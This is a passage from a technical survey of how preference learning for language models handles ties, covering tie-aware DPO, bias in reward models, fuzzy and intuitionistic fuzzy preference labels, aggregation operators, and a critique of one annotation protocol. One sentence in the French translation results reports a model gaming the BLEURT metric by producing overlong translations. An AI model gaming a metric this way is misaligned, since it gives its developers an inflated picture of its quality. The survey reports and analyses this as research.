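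A tie model also changes the loss for a win. Under Rao-Kupper, that loss is −log σ(d − α), which is the margin loss from Llama 2 with a margin of α. On the running pair, its slope is −0.50, twice that of the Bradley-Terry loss, and the slope of Davidson's loss is −0.37. A researcher who replaces ordinary DPO with one of these models and adds tied pairs therefore changes both the loss for wins and the training data.

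### Ties in DPO: translation and summaries

Chen and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward difference as d in both models. They tested the resulting methods on translation from Chinese and French into English, and on summaries of Reddit posts.

In the translation experiments, the language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b generated 32 translations of each sentence. BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one, scored them. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a pair with a clear winner. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties.

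People had chosen between pairs of summaries, but the data included no ties. The researchers first trained a model on all of the choices with ordinary DPO. For each post, they then relabelled the pair with the smallest difference in implicit reward as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, 15% of the data. Under this rule every post contributes one tie, even if people had a clear preference in all of its pairs.

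Ordinary DPO needs a winner in each pair, so for its runs on tied pairs the researchers used the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score, or the summary that the human annotator had chosen, as the winner. They trained models with each method over a range of values of β, then measured the quality of each model's answers and its KL divergence from the reference model, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. The table shows each method's best score and, in brackets, the smallest KL divergence at which it reached that score. It leaves out one Chinese run in which long, repetitive translations inflated the score.

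| Method and training pairs | Chinese, BLEURT | French, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, clear and tied | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson, clear and tied | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

The Chinese results are the strongest evidence for the tie models. Both matched ordinary DPO's score while staying less than half as far from the reference model. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO also kept the model closer to the reference, but lowered the score by half a point.

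On summaries, the advantage appears at short distances. At a distance of about 10, Davidson's model won 67.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and ordinary DPO on clear pairs won 63.7%. But with only 256 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, and every run used the same random seed.

On French, BLEURT overstates the quality of the Rao-Kupper runs. The run in the table scored 31.4 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, compared with 38.9 for ordinary DPO. With β = 1.2, Rao-Kupper's translations were 1.57 times as long as the human ones and scored lower than the untrained model's on COMET, another automatic metric. Chen and colleagues treat this combination as a sign that a model is gaming BLEURT. They say ties can prevent such gaming without hurting performance, which fits their Chinese results better than their French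 ones.

### Why ties keep a model near its reference

Chen and colleagues explain the shorter distances with a formula for the ideal DPO model. If a share p of people prefer the first answer, the ideal model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a tie, p = 0.5 and the last factor is 1, so training should leave the ratio between the two answers unchanged. The same formula provably holds for Davidson's model, with the odds of a win against a loss in place of p/(1 − p).

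A tie in DPO therefore preserves the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of two answers, rather than making the answers equally likely. If the reference model writes one of two equally good apologies a thousand times as often as the other, the ideal model does too. Their total probability can still change, since both can become rarer by the same factor. Ties constrain the model only through this ratio, though the measured distances suggest that this is often enough to keep it close to the reference model.

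### Telling ties from wins

A tie model can also classify new pairs by picking the most probable outcome, but two models can classify the same pair differently. Rao-Kupper classifies the running pair as a win, with a probability of 0.50 against 0.40 for the next most likely outcome. Davidson classifies it as a tie, at 0.46 against 0.40.

Chen and colleagues built 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from Chinese sentences that they had not used in training. They then applied both classifiers to the implicit rewards of each trained model. With β = 0.1, the accuracies in percent were:

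| Trained model | Classifier | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao-Kupper | 60.1 | 87.1 | 33.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied | Rao-Kupper | 67.0 | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied | Rao-Kupper | 73.1 | 74.5 | 71.7 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 65.3 | 84.4 | 46.3 |
| DPO, clear and tied | Davidson | 71.0 | 59.1 | 82.8 |
| Davidson, clear and tied | Davidson | 73.8 | 79.6 | 67.9 |

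Guessing would score 50%. Training with a tie model helped, but part of its lead over ordinary DPO comes from the design of the test, because each tie model was tested with a classifier that used the same cut-point as its training. A cut-point fitted to ordinary DPO's rewards might have narrowed the gap.

It probably could not have fixed the model trained only on clear pairs. That model's reward differences had a standard deviation of 13.2 on tied pairs and 12.0 on clear ones, so it scored near-identical translations about as far apart as very different ones. The Rao-Kupper model's standard deviations were 1.3 on tied pairs and 4.3 on clear ones. This overconfidence on close pairs is the best-documented drawback of discarding ties. A higher β made classification worse for every model, and at β = 1 the Rao-Kupper model's accuracy fell to 58.5%.

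### Two missing comparisons

The version of ordinary DPO that did poorly on tied pairs had to treat one response in each pair as the winner. To test how much the choice of winner mattered, Chen and colleagues swapped winner and loser in every tied pair of summaries. With β = 0.3, ordinary DPO won 58.6% of comparisons before the swap and 60.9% after it. The tie models won 68.0% and 68.8%. The recorded winners evidently contained little information, so ordinary DPO was training on nearly random labels.

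Giving ties a soft label of 0.5 produces the same average gradient as choosing winners by coin flip, without the noise, and requires no new model of ties. Chen and colleagues did not test this option. They also did not train the tie models on clear pairs alone, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the changed loss for wins. Their results therefore show that a tie model handles near-ties better than forcing a winner does, but not that ties need their own probability.

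A related method, from *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence that the loss for wins matters. It also puts the Rao-Kupper model into DPO, with α = 0.5. For the running pair, the probability of a win is then 0.65 and the probability of a tie is 0.19. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and two answers with the same overall score counted as a tie. In one such pair, both answers correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet and both score 8.5, yet one of them is labelled the winner in a widely used version of the dataset.

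Guo and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama 3 models on 20,000 pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. They report that their method consistently predicted preferences better than DPO, both on 1,500 new pairs without ties and on RewardBench. It did better even when the training data contained no ties. In that case it differs from DPO only in its margin of 0.5, so ties can't explain that improvement.

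### Other definitions of a tie

Defining a tie as a small difference in an automatic score is narrow. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) added tests in translation and mathematics to the revised paper, and report that their methods outperformed ordinary DPO in both. Chen's slides describe how they built the new ties.

In the translation test, two translations tied if different metrics ranked them in opposite orders. A similar tie could arise between a short draft that is ready to send and a long explanation that teaches more. The tie models did better than ordinary DPO on every metric when each method used its best β.

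The mathematics test used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and a Qwen model that solved 70.9% of them before this training. When all eight sampled solutions to a problem were correct, the researchers picked two at random as a tied pair. Chen attributes the improvement to the model keeping more of the answers it already got right. This is plausible because a method that trains only on wins would have to skip these problems, which have no wrong solution to use as the loser.

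*Beyond Pairs* (2026) introduces GraphDPO, which samples several solutions to a problem and trains the model to score every correct solution above the incorrect ones. It does not compare correct solutions with each other. On GSM8K, GraphDPO outperformed methods that force all the solutions into a strict order.

GraphDPO keeps tied answers in the training data without pulling their scores together. This seems a better fit for two correct solutions, since there is little reason to preserve the reference model's preference between them. It would be a worse fit for two apologies of equal but unknown quality, because the tie is the only information about them.

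### The bias argument for reward models

The same models can be used to train an ordinary reward model. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) argues that forced choice gives biased rewards if people's real judgements include ties. The paper assumes that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a coin whenever they would have declared a tie.

For the running pair, half of the 40% who see a tie would then choose the first answer. It receives 70% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry loss settles at log(7/3), or 0.85, instead of 1.10. For a true difference d, the learned difference is

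$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}.$$

The bias always moves the learned difference toward zero, by at most log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)). With ν = 3, this limit is 0.51, and the bias is proportionally largest for close pairs, whose gaps shrink by about a quarter.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that people flip a coin when forced to choose between answers they would call tied. In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge perceives a difference even when it is too small to report. If people follow that impression when choosing, they pick the first answer with probability σ(d) = 0.75, and the Bradley-Terry model recovers the true gap of log 3 exactly. The size of the bias therefore depends on how often people ignore the impression. If they flip a coin for half of the would-be ties and follow the impression for the rest, the first answer gets 72.5% of the votes and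 the estimated gap is 0.97. The bias never changes which answer in a pair has the higher score.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, they use the formula to convert the model's current difference into the corresponding true difference, which is larger, and put that into the Bradley-Terry loss. As described, this seems to move the model's difference further from the true value. If 70% of votes go to the first answer, the loss is lowest when the enlarged difference is 0.85, which happens when the model's own difference is only 0.65. Ordinary training would give 0.85, which is closer to the true value of 1.10.

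The corrected method still did better in their tests on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices. With ν = 5, it raised the accuracy of a very small model from 53.3%, barely above chance, to 60.4%. A larger model trained with it won 55.8% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge, and 53.7% when Qwen2 was. If the correction enlarges the bias, these gains can't come from removing it.

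To test ties directly, the researchers asked the same two models whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labeled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the model. The researchers then trained models on mixtures with different shares of ties, using DPO with either the Rao-Kupper or the Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper version's win rate rose with the share of ties and was clearly above 50% when all the pairs were ties.

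A model trained with DPO only on ties should stay where it started. DPO starts from a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward difference is zero at first, and the tie loss has a slope of zero there. The high win rate of the ties-only model then means that the untrained model beat one that had learned from arbitrary winners. This explains the result more simply than Liu, Ge and Zhu's reading that tied samples improve the reward model. Like Chen and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels, the result shows the harm of forcing a winner, but gives little evidence of what a model can learn from ties.

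### Does a reward model need to predict ties?

Liu, Pan and colleagues, who proposed defining grades as shares of people who agree, object to tie models in general. They argue that a reward model need not predict how often people will declare a tie, because later training uses only the scores it gives to answers. They also object that each additional grade would require more parameters.

Modeling ties adds few parameters. The Rao-Kupper model has one threshold, which Afsharrad and colleagues' reward models learn from the data along with billions of other parameters. Chen and colleagues fixed ν by assuming that equal answers tie half the time, and suggest estimating it if real tie rates are available. A learned threshold would still need something like Afsharrad and colleagues' penalty to stop it from growing along with the rewards. Its meaning would also depend on how the ties were labeled.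 If a researcher labels one pair per prompt as a tie, the threshold partly reflects that decision.

A developer who only wants to rank answers doesn't need a model that predicts ties, because training with a soft label of 0.5 pulls the scores of tied answers together without any threshold. A tie model becomes useful when the size of the gap between scores matters, or when someone wants to know whether two answers are interchangeable. In those cases, the model has to match the way people use the tie button.

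The DPO and reward-model experiments can't settle that, because their ties came from automatic metrics or language models. Chen and colleagues and Liu, Ge and Zhu both list the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation. Chen and colleagues add that annotation guidelines usually rule ties out, which may itself make human data fit the Bradley-Terry model better. Human-labelled ties do exist outside training sets. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) fits a variant of the Rao-Kupper model to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots and can declare a tie.

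## Fuzzy and intuitionistic fuzzy preferences: what the degrees mean

Tie models describe how often people choose each option, whereas fuzzy set theory describes a single judgement by degrees, which need not be frequencies. The degrees look like probabilities, and under one common condition they follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so they are easy to misread.

### From fuzzy sets to preference matrices

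*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) proposed sets for categories without a sharp boundary, in which each thing has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. In the set of numbers much greater than 1, for example, 5 has degree 0.01, 10 has degree 0.2 and 100 has degree 0.95. Zadeh calls these values subjective and the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

Fuzzy degrees also combine by different rules from probabilities. If an email is polite to degree 0.75, it is "not polite" to degree 0.25. Zadeh's rule for "or" takes the larger degree, so the email is "polite or not polite" to degree 0.75, whereas the probability of the same statement would be 1.

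A degree can also describe a pair. A fuzzy preference relation is a matrix whose entry r_ij is the degree to which a person prefers option i to option j. Researchers usually require it to be reciprocal, which means that r_ij + r_ji = 1 and that 0.5 stands for indifference. Here is such a matrix for three answers, in which A and B are the running pair:

| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
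| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Orlovsky (1978), in *Decision-making with a fuzzy preference relation*, gave a way to choose an option from such a matrix. Subtracting the two entries for a pair gives a net preference, which is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for A over B. Negative results count as 0. An option's degree of non-dominance is 1 minus the largest net preference for any rival over it. This is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so the method picks A. Tanino's *Fuzzy preference orderings in group decision making* (1984) covers ways to merge several people's matrices into a group matrix.

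### When the matrix has the Bradley-Terry form

Nothing so far stops a person from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Transitivity conditions rule out such cycles by linking the three degrees. Tanino's multiplicative transitivity requires

$$r_{ij}\,r_{jk}\,r_{ki} = r_{ik}\,r_{kj}\,r_{ji}.$$

If no entry is 0 or 1, rearranging gives

$$\frac{r_{ij}}{r_{ji}} \times \frac{r_{jk}}{r_{kj}} = \frac{r_{ik}}{r_{ki}}.$$

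The odds multiply along a chain, so their logarithms add. Now take C as a reference point and give each option the score s_i = log(r_iC / r_Ci). The log-odds of i over j are then s_i − s_j, and reciprocity gives

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. In the matrix above, C scores 0, B scores log 3 and A scores log 9, so the pair in the running example still has a gap of log 3. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this derivation to Good in 1955. Statisticians call the condition the product rule.

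Additive transitivity instead adds the distances from 0.5:

$$(r_{ij}-0.5)+(r_{jk}-0.5) = r_{ik}-0.5.$$

Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to a fourth answer D, each to degree 0.75. The two conditions then imply:

| Comparison | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A over D | 0.96 | 1.25 |

Adding two moderate preferences already reaches the end of the additive scale, and adding a third goes past it. Chiclana, Herrera-Viedma and colleagues (2009) therefore reject the additive condition in *Cardinal Consistency of Reciprocal Preference Relations*. They also show that, given continuity, monotonicity and a few similar requirements, any function that computes r_ik from r_ij and r_jk converts the degrees to another scale, adds them there and converts the sum back. Multiplicative transitivity does this with log-odds.

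Chiclana and colleagues conclude that multiplicative transitivity is the most appropriate condition, because all the permitted functions are equivalent up to a stretching of the scale. But the stretching changes the numbers: two steps of 0.75 combine to 0.90 under multiplicative transitivity and 0.91 under the normal curve, which Thurstone's older model of comparison uses. Chiclana and colleagues' requirements therefore allow curves other than Bradley-Terry, although the practical difference is small.

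### The same 0.75 with different meanings

In the Bradley-Terry model, 0.75 means that the first answer wins 75% of the time. In fuzzy set theory, the same number usually stands for the intensity of a preference, but usage varies. In *Preferences and Consistency Issues in Group Decision Making*, Chiclana, Herrera-Viedma and colleagues call the degrees strengths of preference, but they also call a value between 0.5 and 1 an uncertain preference and a value of 1 a certain one.

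For the two drafts that differ by one misspelled word, the frequency and the certainty are both 1, while the strength might be only 0.55.

The role of the product rule also depends on how the degrees are read. In fuzzy decision theory it is a standard for a person's judgements, and someone whose matrix breaks it is inconsistent. Chiclana and colleagues suggest that a group could give less weight to less consistent members, and that the rule could be used to fill in comparisons a person was unable to make. If someone entered 0.75 for A over B and for B over C but could not compare A with C, the rule would fill in 0.90 for A over C, recording a confident preference where the person had hesitated.

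For observed choices, the rule is a hypothesis that data can refute. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Among votes that were not ties, it held well for unrelated models but failed for closely related ones. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct contests, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of one model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, which would turn a predicted 75% into 82%. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so people judge them on those details alone.

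### Support, opposition and hesitation

When each pair gets only one number, 0.5 covers every reason for a tie, and other values have a similar problem. Kreinovich, Kosheleva and colleagues (2026), in *All Modern AI Needs Is Intuitionistic Fuzzy*, compare two statements. The first has many arguments for it and half as many against. The second has two very weak arguments for it and one against. Ordinary fuzzy logic gives both a degree of 2/3.

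Krassimir Atanassov's intuitionistic fuzzy sets, which date from the 1980s, use two degrees that need not add up to 1. For the statement "the first answer is better", write μ for support and ν for opposition. The hesitation degree π is the remainder:

$$\mu + \nu \le 1, \qquad \pi = 1 - \mu - \nu.$$

An annotator comparing the draft that explains the student's illness with the draft that keeps it private might find good reasons on both sides and enter 0.4 for support, 0.4 for opposition and 0.2 for hesitation. For the two claims about how late the university accepts work, an annotator with almost no idea which is right might enter 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A single fuzzy degree would be 0.5 in both cases.

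Two summary numbers are common in this literature. The score is μ − ν, the net support, and the accuracy is μ + ν. Despite its name, accuracy measures how far the annotator has committed to a view, not whether the view is correct. The table adds two labels in which support is three times opposition, as in the running pair:

| Label | Score | Accuracy | Interval from μ to 1 − ν |
|---|---|---|---|
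| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| (0.15, 0.05, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.95 |

The usual ranking rule compares scores first and uses accuracy to break ties, so (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) ranks above (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). This makes sense for choosing between a well-known job candidate and a little-known one, but it doesn't help determine which response an annotator prefers, because both labels have a net support of zero.

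To train an ordinary reward model, a developer has to turn each label into a single target. One method ignores hesitation and divides support by the sum of support and opposition. This gives both three-to-one labels a target of 0.75 and a reward gap of log 3, even though one records a firm impression and the other a faint one. Another method splits the hesitation evenly between support and opposition, which gives targets of 0.70 and 0.55 and reward gaps of 0.85 and 0.20. This treats ignorance as evidence that the answers are close. The choice is the same as the earlier one between discarding ties and splitting them, except that it applies within a single judgement.

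Kreinovich and colleagues propose a way for a network to output all three degrees. Let x₊ and x₋ be its raw outputs for "yes" and "no", and add a positive constant C to the usual formula for converting them to probabilities:

$$\mu = \frac{e^{x_+}}{e^{x_+}+e^{x_-}+C}, \qquad \nu = \frac{e^{x_-}}{e^{x_+}+e^{x_-}+C}, \qquad \pi = \frac{C}{e^{x_+}+e^{x_-}+C}.$$

With C = 1, two outputs of log 2 give (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and two outputs of −log 8 give (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Adding the same amount to both outputs changes the hesitation, so a developer could not use an existing reward model's scores unchanged, because their overall level is arbitrary. Even if that level reflected quality, two plainly bad answers would be treated as "don't know". The proposal is easy to implement, but Kreinovich and colleagues report no experiments with it.

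### Intervals and the disputed name

The interval in the table carries the same information as the label. Support and opposition can be calculated from its ends, and its width is the hesitation. *Terminological difficulties in fuzzy set theory* (Dubois et al., 2005) notes that Atanassov's sets have the same mathematical structure as interval-valued fuzzy sets. If so, annotators could enter a range instead of separate degrees of support and opposition.

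Pękala, Grochowalski and Szmidt (2021), in *New Transitivity of Atanassov's Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets in a Decision Making Model*, reply that hesitation should count as a third term, which can be divided between support and opposition. In their example, two colleagues cooperate well to degree 0.7 and badly to degree 0.2, which leaves 0.1 as hesitation. In the best case for a new project, all the hesitation goes to support, giving 0.8 for and 0.2 against. In the worst case, it all goes to opposition, giving 0.7 for and 0.3 against. If 40% goes to support, the result is 0.74 for and 0.26 against. They argue that this produces two intervals, one for support and one for opposition, rather than a single interval.

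This reply is mathematically weak, because the third term follows from the other two, and the part of the hesitation that goes to support determines the part that goes to opposition. A better reply is that the annotator has a different task in each case. With an interval, the annotator gives a range for one degree they don't know exactly, while with Atanassov's label they rate support and opposition separately. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this difference. "Somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6" sounds like mild indifference, and few people would think to use it to report strong reasons on both sides.

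Dubois and colleagues also objected to the word "intuitionistic". Intuitionistic logic does not accept the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Atanassov chose the name because the new sets don't obey that law either. Negating a statement swaps its support and opposition, and "or" takes the larger support and the smaller opposition. If "the first answer is better" has the label (0.4, 0.4), then "it is better or it isn't" also gets (0.4, 0.4) instead of (1, 0).

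Cattaneo and Ciucci, in *Basic Intuitionistic Principles in Fuzzy Set Theories and Its Extensions*, reply that failing the law of excluded middle is not enough to make a theory intuitionistic. Atanassov's negation swaps support and opposition, so negating twice restores the original label, while intuitionistic logic rejects the general rule that a double negation implies the original statement. That logic also treats "it is better and it isn't" as always false, but Atanassov's rules give it (0.4, 0.4) too. Zadeh's ordinary fuzzy sets also fail the law of excluded middle, as the polite email showed, so Atanassov's reason would make them intuitionistic.

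Atanassov defended the name "intuitionistic fuzzy sets" (IFS) by pointing to more than 800 papers that used it, and warned that a change would cause "terminological chaos". Cattaneo and Ciucci reply that the number of papers shows interest in the idea but has no bearing on whether the name is right. They would keep the initials and let the I stand for another word, such as "incomplete". The dispute doesn't affect any calculation with preference labels.

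### Combining two people's labels

Suppose two people compare the candid draft with the private one. The first enters (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) in favour of candour, and the second enters the mirror image, (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Zeshui Xu's weighted averaging operator, published in 2007, is a standard way to combine such labels. For two people with weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to 1, it gives

$$\mu = 1-(1-\mu_1)^{w_1}(1-\mu_2)^{w_2}, \qquad \nu = \nu_1^{w_1}\,\nu_2^{w_2}.$$

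With equal weights, support is 1 − √(0.3 × 0.9) = 0.48 and opposition is √(0.1 × 0.7) = 0.26. The group favours the candid draft, although the two people's judgments are exact opposites. If the private draft had appeared first on the screen, the group would have favoured that one under the same calculation.

The reason is that the operator treats support and opposition differently. It combines support in the way one calculates the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, and opposition in the way one calculates the chance that they all do. If one person enters an opposition of 0, the group's opposition is 0 whatever everyone else thinks. Pękala and colleagues list several other operators, which give different results for the same two people:

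| Operator | Support | Opposition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's weighted average | 0.48 | 0.26 | +0.22 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.26 | 0.48 | −0.22 |
| Largest support, smallest opposition | 0.70 | 0.10 | +0.60 |
| Smallest support, largest opposition | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.60 |

The choice of operator therefore determines which option wins. Different operators may suit different tasks. When people rate how well a single option meets a criterion, support and opposition are not interchangeable, and a cautious committee may want to give objections extra weight. In side-by-side annotation, however, the order of the answers is arbitrary, so swapping them should swap support and opposition and change nothing else. Of the five operators here, only the arithmetic mean meets this requirement.

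But the mean, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), is the same as the label of one person who is torn. As with reward differences, pooling hides whether people disagree with each other or one person is torn, so a dataset should keep the individual labels.

Group decision theory offers an alternative to averaging. In 2002 Eulalia Szmidt and Janusz Kacprzyk applied intuitionistic fuzzy preference relations to the search for a core, the set of options that no rival defeats by a required majority. Hesitation can leave the outcome open. Suppose a rival needs three of five people to defeat an answer. Two people clearly prefer the rival, two clearly prefer the answer, and the fifth gives the rival (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Once the hesitation resolves, the fifth person's degree for the rival could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, on either side of 0.5. The answer's place in the core then depends on that one person, so the group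 can see whom to ask for a closer look, which an average would not have shown.

### What a support of 0.4 means

All this arithmetic assumes that the degrees have a definite meaning. If annotators define a grade as the share of people who agree, a developer can check it by collecting votes. Without such a definition, an annotator who enters a support of 0.4 has nothing to check it against, and a colleague with the same view might enter 0.6.

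Counting people is one way to give the degrees a testable meaning. If four out of ten people choose the first answer, four choose the second and two abstain, the label is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If one person chooses the first, another chooses the second and eight abstain, it is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). But these are ordinary statistics about a group. A model with a third outcome could handle them without fuzzy sets, and they don't give a meaning to one person's 0.4.

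A more modest approach is to use only the order of the degrees, so that 0.6 means more support than 0.4 from the same annotator. Ordinal regression could then learn how much support each level represents. But the hesitation degree cannot then be calculated, because subtracting support and opposition from 1 makes sense only if both use the same units.

A different difficulty arises when the two answers are interchangeable apologies. An annotator who sees no reason to prefer either could enter (0, 0, 1), which looks like total ignorance, or (0.5, 0.5, 0), which looks like an evenly split judgement. Neither entry fits an annotator who is certain that the answers are equally good.

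Chiclana and colleagues describe an older scheme that avoids this by having a person judge whether each answer is at least as good as the other. Two yeses mean that the answers are equal, two noes mean that the person can't compare them, and one of each means that the person prefers the answer that got the yes. In a graded version, the two apologies would get degrees of 1 and 1. Atanassov's labels don't allow that pair, because their two degrees can't add up to more than 1.

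## An annotation protocol with support, opposition and hesitation

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) built a protocol for side-by-side annotation from the degrees in Atanassov's *Intuitionistic fuzzy sets*. The protocol includes sliders, formulas for combining labels and measures of label quality. Du compared it with a binary choice and a Likert scale, a numbered scale used in surveys.

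### Two ratings instead of one comparison

The annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then follows written guidelines to rate each answer separately, using sliders to set its degrees of support and opposition. Each pair of answers therefore produces four numbers.

These numbers are absolute ratings, one for each answer, whereas the labels in the previous section described a single statement, "the first answer is better". The ratings show how good each answer is, which a comparison leaves out. Two good apologies might each get (0.8, 0.1), and two useless replies (0.1, 0.8). An annotator who is certain that the two apologies are equally good can record that.

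But absolute ratings can also fail to show which draft the annotator prefers. Suppose two drafts both tell the student that the university accepts work five days late, and one of them misspells "assignment". An annotator who doesn't know the rule might give both drafts roughly (0.3, 0.1), with a hesitation of 0.6, but still be sure which is better, because the unknown rule affects both equally. If instead one draft says five days and the other says ten, the annotator could give the same ratings with no idea which is better. Only asking the annotator to compare the two drafts directly would distinguish these cases.

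Absolute ratings also require each annotator to keep a steady standard from one item to the next, and such verdicts tend to drift.

### Combining criteria and people

Du combines the degrees across criteria and across annotators, using weights. The averaging operator is meant to be Xu's, but as printed it lacks the "1 −" at the start of the formula for support. It amounts to

$$\mu = \prod_j (1-\mu_j)^{w_j}, \qquad \nu = \prod_j \nu_j^{w_j}.$$

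The average of two identical labels should be that same label. The printed formula instead turns two labels of (0.8, 0.1) into (0.2, 0.1), and two labels of (0.1, 0.8) into (0.9, 0.8). The second result breaks the rule that the degrees can't exceed 1 in total. Net support is 0.1 in both cases, so an answer that everyone likes ties with one that everyone dislikes. When all the labels for an answer agree and the weights sum to 1, the formula always gives a net support of 1 − μ − ν, the hesitation degree, so it would rank such answers by how unsure people were about them.

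This is probably a typing error, since a ranking made this way would be useless. Without the code, nobody can check which formula the experiments used.

Xu's correct operator also has problems here. Suppose an answer gets support and opposition scores of (0.1, 0.9) for correctness and (0.9, 0) for formatting, and the two criteria have equal weight. The combined support is 1 − √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.7. The combined opposition is 0, because zero opposition on one criterion makes the total zero regardless of the other scores. A wrong answer with flawless formatting therefore gets a net support of 0.7.

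When the operator combines labels from different people, it favors divisive answers. If two people give the candid draft the same opposed labels as before, its net support is again 0.22, and it beats a bland draft that both rate (0.4, 0.4). A plain average scores the two drafts equally. However, the order of the answers on the screen no longer affects the result, because each answer has its own label.

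Du adds a normalisation step for combined labels whose degrees total more than 1. Neither a plain weighted average nor Xu's operator can produce such a label when the annotator weights sum to 1, but Du doesn't require them to. Suppose two people both enter (0.6, 0.2), each with a weight of 0.8. The weighted sums are 0.96 and 0.32, which total 1.28. Dividing by that total gives (0.75, 0.25), which would erase the hesitation the protocol was designed to collect, although both people had left 0.2 undecided.

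### An agreement index with a high floor

Du measures agreement as 1 minus half the average distance between two annotators' labels, on a scale where complete opposites are 1 apart. Because the distance is halved, the index can't fall below 0.5. With five annotators, the lowest possible value is 0.6, when two people enter full support, two enter full opposition and one enters full hesitation.

Other patterns of answers give these values, on average:

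| What the annotators do | Agreement index |
|---|---|
| Everyone enters (0.4, 0.4) for every answer | 1.00 |
| Everyone picks a permitted label at random | 0.82 |
| Each makes a forced choice, with a 75% chance of picking the first answer | 0.81 |
| Each makes a forced choice by tossing a coin | 0.75 |

The last two rows treat each choice as full support or full opposition. Annotators who set their sliders at random would score higher than people who make real choices on the running pair, because random labels are often close together. Annotators who kept their sliders at one setting would get a perfect score.

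No agreement value in the paper is higher than the 0.82 expected from random labels, so the index is not evidence that Du's annotators agreed more than chance would produce. This doesn't prove that they were guessing, because people who use the ends of the scale disagree by larger distances. A better measure would compare the observed distances with those between labels for unrelated items, much as Cohen's kappa corrects for chance.

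The paper also doesn't report which index was used to measure agreement in the other two groups. If it was a different index, the three figures aren't comparable. If it was the same one, the sliders had an advantage, because random labels score 0.82 with sliders and 0.75 with forced choice.

### Fifteen annotators in three groups

Du divided 15 annotators into three groups of five, one for each format. The items came from three datasets, 1,000 from each. Du reports that the fuzzy format improved agreement between annotators, annotators' agreement with their own earlier judgements, and reward-model accuracy. Du also reports a 15.7% reduction in annotation time and a 12.3% improvement in win rate against baseline models.

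The improvement in win rate is relative, and the rate itself rose from 0.623 to 0.699, or 7.6 percentage points. In Bradley-Terry terms, the average gap over the baseline grew from 0.50 to 0.84. If the gain is real, it is large compared with most of the results for graded labels and ties.

The time saving is surprising, because setting sliders for two answers should take longer than picking one. Even naming a single price took Whitfill and Slocum's annotators longer than a plain choice. Sliders might save time if people no longer agonise over close pairs, but the slider group may also have happened to include faster people. If the standard deviation of people's average speeds is a quarter of the mean, the difference between the averages of two random groups of five would have a standard error of about 16% of the mean, even if both groups used the same interface. Labelling more items would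 do little to reduce this error, since the same five people in each group would label them all.

Self-agreement has the same problem. In a stronger design, every annotator would use all three formats on different items, so that careful or fast people affected each format equally. Figures for individual annotators would also help, because they could show whether all five people in one group did better than all five in another. Chance alone would put a given group ahead in this way only once in 252 cases.

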